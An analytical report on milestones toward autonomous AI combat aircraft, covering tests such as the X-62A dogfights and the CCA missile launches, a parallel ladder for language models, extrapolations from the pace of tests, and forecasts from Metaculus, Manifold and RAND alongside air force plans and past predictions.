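AI pilots have publicly reached the first four of eight milestones between a simulated dogfight and sustained use in war. The remaining four add, in order, several opponents trying to win, jamming, a whole mission, and a real enemy. Forecasters answering related questions mostly gave dates in the early 2030s, but there were few of them, and none of the questions is about effective autonomous combat.

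### Eight milestones for combat aircraft

The table gives each milestone a test that an outsider could check. For the fifth, the AI has to win at least 15 of 20 fights, which would happen only about 2 per cent of the time if the two sides were evenly matched. "Not met publicly" means that nobody has published a result that meets the test, though a military may have achieved one in secret.

| Milestone | Observable test | Status | Closest public result |
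|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Win simulated dogfights | An AI pilot beats an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator | Met, August 2020 | Heron Systems' program won 5–0 |
| 2. Dogfight in a real fighter | An AI pilot flies a real fighter against a crewed one, and the safety pilots never have to take over | Met, September 2023 | X-62A against an F-16, with no published score |
| 3. Intercept on live sensors | An AI pilot reaches an attacking position behind or near a real aircraft without receiving data from it | Met, April 2026 at the latest | 27 intercepts of a T-38 |
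| 4. Fire a missile from an uncrewed aircraft | An uncrewed jet launches a live air-to-air missile | Met, November 2025 | The Kizilelma hit a jet-powered target |
| 5. Win missile combat against several crewed opponents | AI pilots win at least 15 of 20 fights against two or more crewed fighters whose pilots may use any safe tactic | Not met publicly | Centaur against one crewed Gripen D, with simulated missiles and no published score |
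| 6. Do the same under jamming | The AI passes the fifth test while its opponents jam radar, radio and satellite navigation | Not met publicly | Centaur without command-and-control data in some runs |
| 7. Direct a mixed formation for a whole mission | Software assigns every task from launch to return, against an opponent who adapts, while a commander sets only the aim and the limits | Not met publicly | Three drones dividing up one attack in Ukraine |
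| 8. Sustained use in war | An air force uses such formations for months with acceptable losses | Not met publicly | Small attack drones, with disputed claims about their autonomy |

The missile launch is the weakest evidence of autonomy among the milestones that AI or uncrewed aircraft have reached. At the end of November 2026, the YFQ-42A became the second American CCA to fire a missile and the first CCA to fire one from an internal weapons bay, which helps it stay hidden from radar (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely. The target was digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The YFQ-44A also fired at a simulated target in July (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).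 The Turkish and Australian aircraft hit real targets.

Some recent tests have come closer to the fifth milestone. In December 2025 the US Navy used Shield AI's Hivemind software to fly two jet-powered target drones in a combat test that mixed real and simulated aircraft. *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), from the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, reports that a virtual F/A-18 ordered the drones to defend certain patrol areas, and that they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter. NAVAIR does not report whether the drones would have won.

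On 26 October 2026, several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, which *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes as a first. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft or which models took part (UA.News, *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*). The company also says its Hivemind software carried out the F-22 pilot's orders to a YFQ-44A earlier that month (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). The Air Force had withheld the software's name, the manoeuvres and the simulated combat tasks (Airforce Technology, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). These flights show that the software can coordinate real jets and take orders from a fighter, but they are weak evidence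 of how well it fights because they had no opponent or score.

A larger exercise called Emerald Flag could provide better evidence. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, describes it as a new chance to see how CCAs work with crewed aircraft. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, expected both types to take part in December 2026. The exercise would help settle the fifth milestone only if crewed fighters opposed the drones and the Air Force published the results, which it declined to do for the score of the X-62A's dogfights in 2023.

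### Which steps depend on others

Only some of these milestones build on earlier ones. AI pilots needed the simulator before the real dogfight because they learned to fly there, and nobody would have put an untested program in a jet with two people aboard. Turkey's missile launch hardly depended on AI pilots, since a remotely controlled aircraft could have done the same. It came five months before the X-62A's intercepts using live sensors.

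Missile combat against crewed opponents depends heavily on live sensors, because an enemy will not transmit its position as the F-16 did in 2023. Test pilots will fight with simulated missiles, so an aircraft that has never carried a weapon could reach the fifth milestone.

It will probably come from an aircraft with a pilot aboard. DARPA's *AIR*, which describes the agency's programme for AI pilots beyond visual range, says that developers will start with crewed F-16s and later move the software to an uncrewed aircraft. DARPA also lists problems that earlier research avoided, including fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, and a deceptive adversary about whom the AI knows little. HAVE HEAT began to address the sensor problem. The fifth and sixth milestones require solutions to most of the other problems, and James Valpiani, who then ran the programme, acknowledged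 in July that "many hard questions remain" (DARPA, 2026).

If an AI pilot needs approval by radio before it fires, jamming could make it lose even if its flying and sensors were unaffected. An air force could pass the sixth test by giving approval in advance, by keeping a crewed fighter nearby, or by dropping the approval requirement. A pass would mean something different in each case, so a published score should come with the rules for firing.

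A program that directs a mixed formation needs units that can carry out its orders under jamming and fire, but engineers can develop the program in simulation while other teams improve the individual aircraft. The seventh milestone could therefore follow the sixth quickly, though it could take many more years if command turns out to be the harder problem.

War can change the order in which milestones are reached. Ukraine and Russia use small drones that have passed none of the tests for fighters, because the drones are cheap and the need is urgent. An air force that was losing a war might send out uncrewed fighters before they had beaten crewed ones in trials. This would not meet the eighth milestone until the aircraft had achieved their missions for months at a bearable cost.

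### A shorter ladder for language models

Language models follow a separate sequence of milestones that joins the main one near the seventh milestone. In this table, "partly met" means that a model has passed part of the test.

| Milestone | Observable test | Status | Closest public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle cockpit emergencies | A model solves every *AeroCopilotBench* task on all three attempts without breaking a safety rule | Partly met | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 53% of the tasks on all three attempts |
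| Write the software for a whole drone mission | A model's average run, and not just its best, matches the human baseline, and the real drone completes the mission repeatedly | Partly met | GPT-6 Astra passed Drone-Bench, and Andon Labs filmed a flight |
| Write software that copes with resistance | The software usually works when the other side evades, hides or sets out decoys | Not met publicly | None of five models did this consistently in simulation |
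| Train a learned pilot | A model chooses the reward, the network and the practice fights, and the resulting pilot beats one from human engineers | Not met publicly | Models trained controllers for legged robots and a pinball game |
| Direct learned pilots in real time | A team wins more simulated fights with a language model in command than with a scripted commander, and the simulation never pauses | Not met publicly | HIMA planned for an army in StarCraft II while scripts moved the units |

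Writing software that copes with resistance builds on writing software for an unopposed mission, because a drone must be able to find its way between two rooms before its response to decoys matters. Handling cockpit emergencies is a more separate skill, in which the model has to read instruments and act in the right order while a person flies. That skill would help a model supervise a learned pilot, which also requires noticing a fault and responding without making things worse.

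A language model doesn't have to train AI pilots before directing them, because human engineers have already trained some. Selmonaj and colleagues also built a program that commands teams of ten simulated F-16s. Researchers could replace that program with a language model and compare the results, so the last test in the table needs no real aircraft and could take place soon.

If a missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, a model that needs 2 to 8 seconds per reply could give between 3 and 15 orders in that time. In a dogfight, it might give only one before the aircraft passed each other. A model is therefore more likely to succeed first in combat beyond visual range than in a dogfight, but it would still have to keep to a plan, which models did badly in StarCraft.

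Language models have recently reached their milestones faster than AI pilots have reached theirs, as the models' quick progress on Drone-Bench shows. But testing a new model on a benchmark costs little, while each test of an AI pilot requires a jet, a range and a safety crew.

### The pace since 2020

Public dates give a rough measure of how quickly AI pilots have advanced. Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, a Vietnamese news report, dates the first 12 AI test flights to December 2022 and the dogfights with a crewed F-16 to 2023. The dogfights took place that September. Kohler dates the intercepts on live sensors to April 2026.

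| Event | Date | Months since the simulated win | Months since the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilot wins 5–0 in a simulator | August 2020 | 0 | |
| First AI flights in the X-62A | December 2022 | 28 | 28 |
| Dogfight with a crewed F-16 | September 2023 | 37 | 9 |
| Intercepts on live sensors | April 2026 | 68 | 31 |

The average gap is 68 ÷ 3, or about 23 months. If each of the four remaining milestones took that long, one after another:

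date of the last milestone ≈ April 2026 + (4 × 22.7 months) ≈ November 2033

With the shortest gap between milestones, 9 months, the first of the four, missile combat against several crewed opponents, would come in January 2027 and the last in April 2029. With the longest gap, 31 months, the first would come in November 2028 and the last in August 2036.

These dates could easily change because they depend on three gaps and on the choice of events. In June 2025 the AI pilot Centaur used a Gripen's own sensors, along with a radar aircraft, in a fight with a crewed opponent. If that flight counts as the first use of live sensors, the series reaches that point after 58 months instead of 68. The same calculation then gives November 2031, which moves the estimate by two years.

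The gaps also don't measure how long the technical work took. Lockheed Martin says it needed only three months to put its AI agents on the X-62A and test them on the ground before the intercepts. Most of the 31-month gap therefore reflects when the Air Force had the money, aircraft and desire to run such a test. The Air Force now has six converted F-16s as well as the X-62A, which should allow more frequent flights. Shield AI expects air crews will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day.

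On the other hand, the remaining steps are bigger. Earlier tests usually changed one thing at a time, such as replacing a simulated target with a real one. Missile combat against several crewed fighters simultaneously adds more aircraft, real sensors and opponents who learn. No test schedule can produce sustained use in war. Some milestones may already have been reached unannounced, as Lockheed Martin did not publish the April intercepts until August.

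### What forecasters expect

The closest dated forecast is from Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events. On 19 May 2025 it opened a question on when a G20 country will field lethal AI weapon systems of any kind with no human in the loop. Later that year, 17 forecasters had answered, and their median was May 2031. The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to July 2037, and the forecasters gave a 7.4 per cent chance to a date after January 2050. No newer value seems to be available.

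The Metaculus question is about permission and deployment, so a weapon could satisfy it even if it performed poorly. A cheap drone that attacks vehicles would count, as would a fighter. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, Russia, a G20 member, had fielded such a weapon three months before the question opened. Forecasters who expected 2031 presumably required stronger proof or an official announcement. If an air force had highly effective AI pilots but kept a person in the loop, the answer would still be no.

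The middle half of the Metaculus forecast nearly matches the range of April 2029 to August 2036 estimated from the pace of past tests. The match is mostly a coincidence and shouldn't raise confidence in either range, because the Metaculus forecast concerns a country's willingness to field a weapon, while the other range is based on test flights at uneven intervals.

Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, has a market titled *Will the United States Air Force integrate an autonomous, AI-controlled fighter jet*, which covers aircraft "like Lockheed's VISTA X-62" joining the active fleet by 2040. In April 2025 the price implied a 74 per cent chance, apparently based on bets by about 20 traders. One trader was an automated account running GPT-4, which had bet on yes when the market stood at about 61 per cent.

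Turning the 74 per cent into a date requires an assumption. If the chance were the same each year for 15 years:

0.74 = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)¹⁵

If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 8.6 per cent a year, and the cumulative chance would pass 50 per cent around the start of 2033. The true yearly chance is almost certainly lower at first and higher later, which would make that date later. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the truth, but that average covers many markets and is weak evidence of how accurate a small market that closes in 2041 will be.

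The market's rules exclude aircraft in testing and require official confirmation that a "fully autonomous" fighter has joined the fleet, but they don't require it to fight. The Air Force gives its CCAs fighter designations but calls them semi-autonomous, so by 2032 it may have hundreds of uncrewed aircraft in service while traders still disagree about whether any of them counts.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's older and much narrower question, *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021), asked forecasters in August 2021 whether the US military would admit, within the following four full quarters, to using a drone that identified and attacked a human target by itself. RAND used the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, under which the machine selects and attacks the target without human intervention. The question closed in January 2022, and an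 administrator later voided it. It has no published probability, so it can't serve as a forecast now.

The question's wording shows how much the choice of event matters. A single attack by a small drone would have made the answer yes if an official had acknowledged it, but a secret attack would have left the answer at no. The answer would also have been no if autonomous fighters had shot down only uncrewed aircraft that year, because the target had to be human.

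In *When will the USAF's Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) fighter aircraft reach*, Metaculus also asks about the first stage of service for the next American fighter, now the F-47. The median was March 2031, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to April 2035. Only five people had answered, possibly before the Air Force chose the design in 2025. The aircraft is crewed, so the forecast has no bearing on how well software fights. But if both Metaculus medians were right, the United States would receive a new crewed fighter in the same year that some G20 country fielded lethal weapons with no human in the loop.

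A forecasting question could track effective autonomous combat more closely by using the fifth milestone. Forecasters would estimate when a government will publish results from a series of at least 20 missile fights in which AI pilots beat two or more crewed fighters three times out of four. No forecasting site appears to have such a question.

### What air forces and manufacturers plan

The US Air Force has the most detailed official schedule. Its June goal was 150 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), and Trevithick reports that its present goal is 500. If it reached the first goal at the end of 2030 and the second at the end of 2032, it would have to add about 175 aircraft a year in between. According to UA.News, it has asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal year 2027 and another $1.37 billion for research and development.

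These dates are more credible than a forecast from 20 people using play money, because they come with a budget request. But they are delivery dates for aircraft, and the U.S. Air Force could deliver all 500 on time with pilots choosing every target. It describes the planned fleet as both "combat-ready" and "semi-autonomous". The choice of software in 2027 may be more informative about autonomy, because the Air Force intends to base its payments partly on what operators think of the product.

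Shield AI has an earlier and more ambitious target. It has built a full-scale prototype of the X-Bat, an uncrewed fighter about twice the size of the first CCAs that would take off and land vertically. Daleo reports in *Shield AI Builds Full-Scale Autonomous VTOL Fighter Prototype* that the company aims to fly a mission-capable version in 2028 and begin production in 2029. One commander would direct a team of X-Bats, even with poor communications and no satellite navigation. This is closer to the seventh milestone than anything in the official plans, but it is a company's goal, announced before the aircraft had flown, and the first tests will concern take-off and landing.

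DARPA's programme for AI pilots has a planned order of stages but no public dates. According to Aerospace America, Valpiani called the coming flights "the final step in proving out the technology", because they will include uncertainty, deception and degraded equipment. The last stage, four aircraft against four, roughly matches the fifth milestone, and jamming is part of the sixth. The programme's scores, if published, would be far better evidence than any of the forecasts.

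### Earlier predictions

People have been predicting the end of the fighter pilot for almost 70 years. In 1957 a British defence review said the Royal Air Force was unlikely to need a fighter more advanced than the one then in development, because guided missiles would take over the job. TechCentral describes that year's predictions of the fighter pilot's end as premature. Missiles took over much of the shooting, but crewed fighters continued to carry them.

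In 2015 Ray Mabus, then secretary of the US Navy, said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy bought. In 2025 Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly said an upcoming combat jet, one generation after the F-35, could be the Navy's last crewed one. Mabus will not be proven wrong until the Navy buys that jet, but by 2025 the Navy's plans no longer assumed he was right.

Both predictions came from senior officials with access to secret information, so current officials' confidence is not a strong reason to believe their forecasts. The evidence has changed since then, though. No program could fly a fighter in 1957, and none had fought a crewed jet by 2015.

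Other predictions have been too cautious. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told Wired that a computer might need another ten years to beat the best players. Less than two years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the game's greatest players. The Air Force also awarded the production contracts for CCAs four months ahead of its own schedule.

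The air force commander's forecast that robot warfare was "centuries away" can't be proved wrong yet, and it isn't clear what he would have counted as robot warfare. But a pilot who heard the forecast could have lived to see software dogfight an F-16 in 2023 and intercept a T-38 in 2026.

Coulom's forecast of when a program would become skilled was too late, while the 1957 review and Mabus gave forecasts of when air forces would give up crewed aircraft that were too early. A few well-remembered cases can't establish a rule, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A program can improve as fast as its developers can train it, whereas a fighter stays in service for decades, and the air force that bought it has trained pilots and planned its bases and budgets for crewed aircraft.
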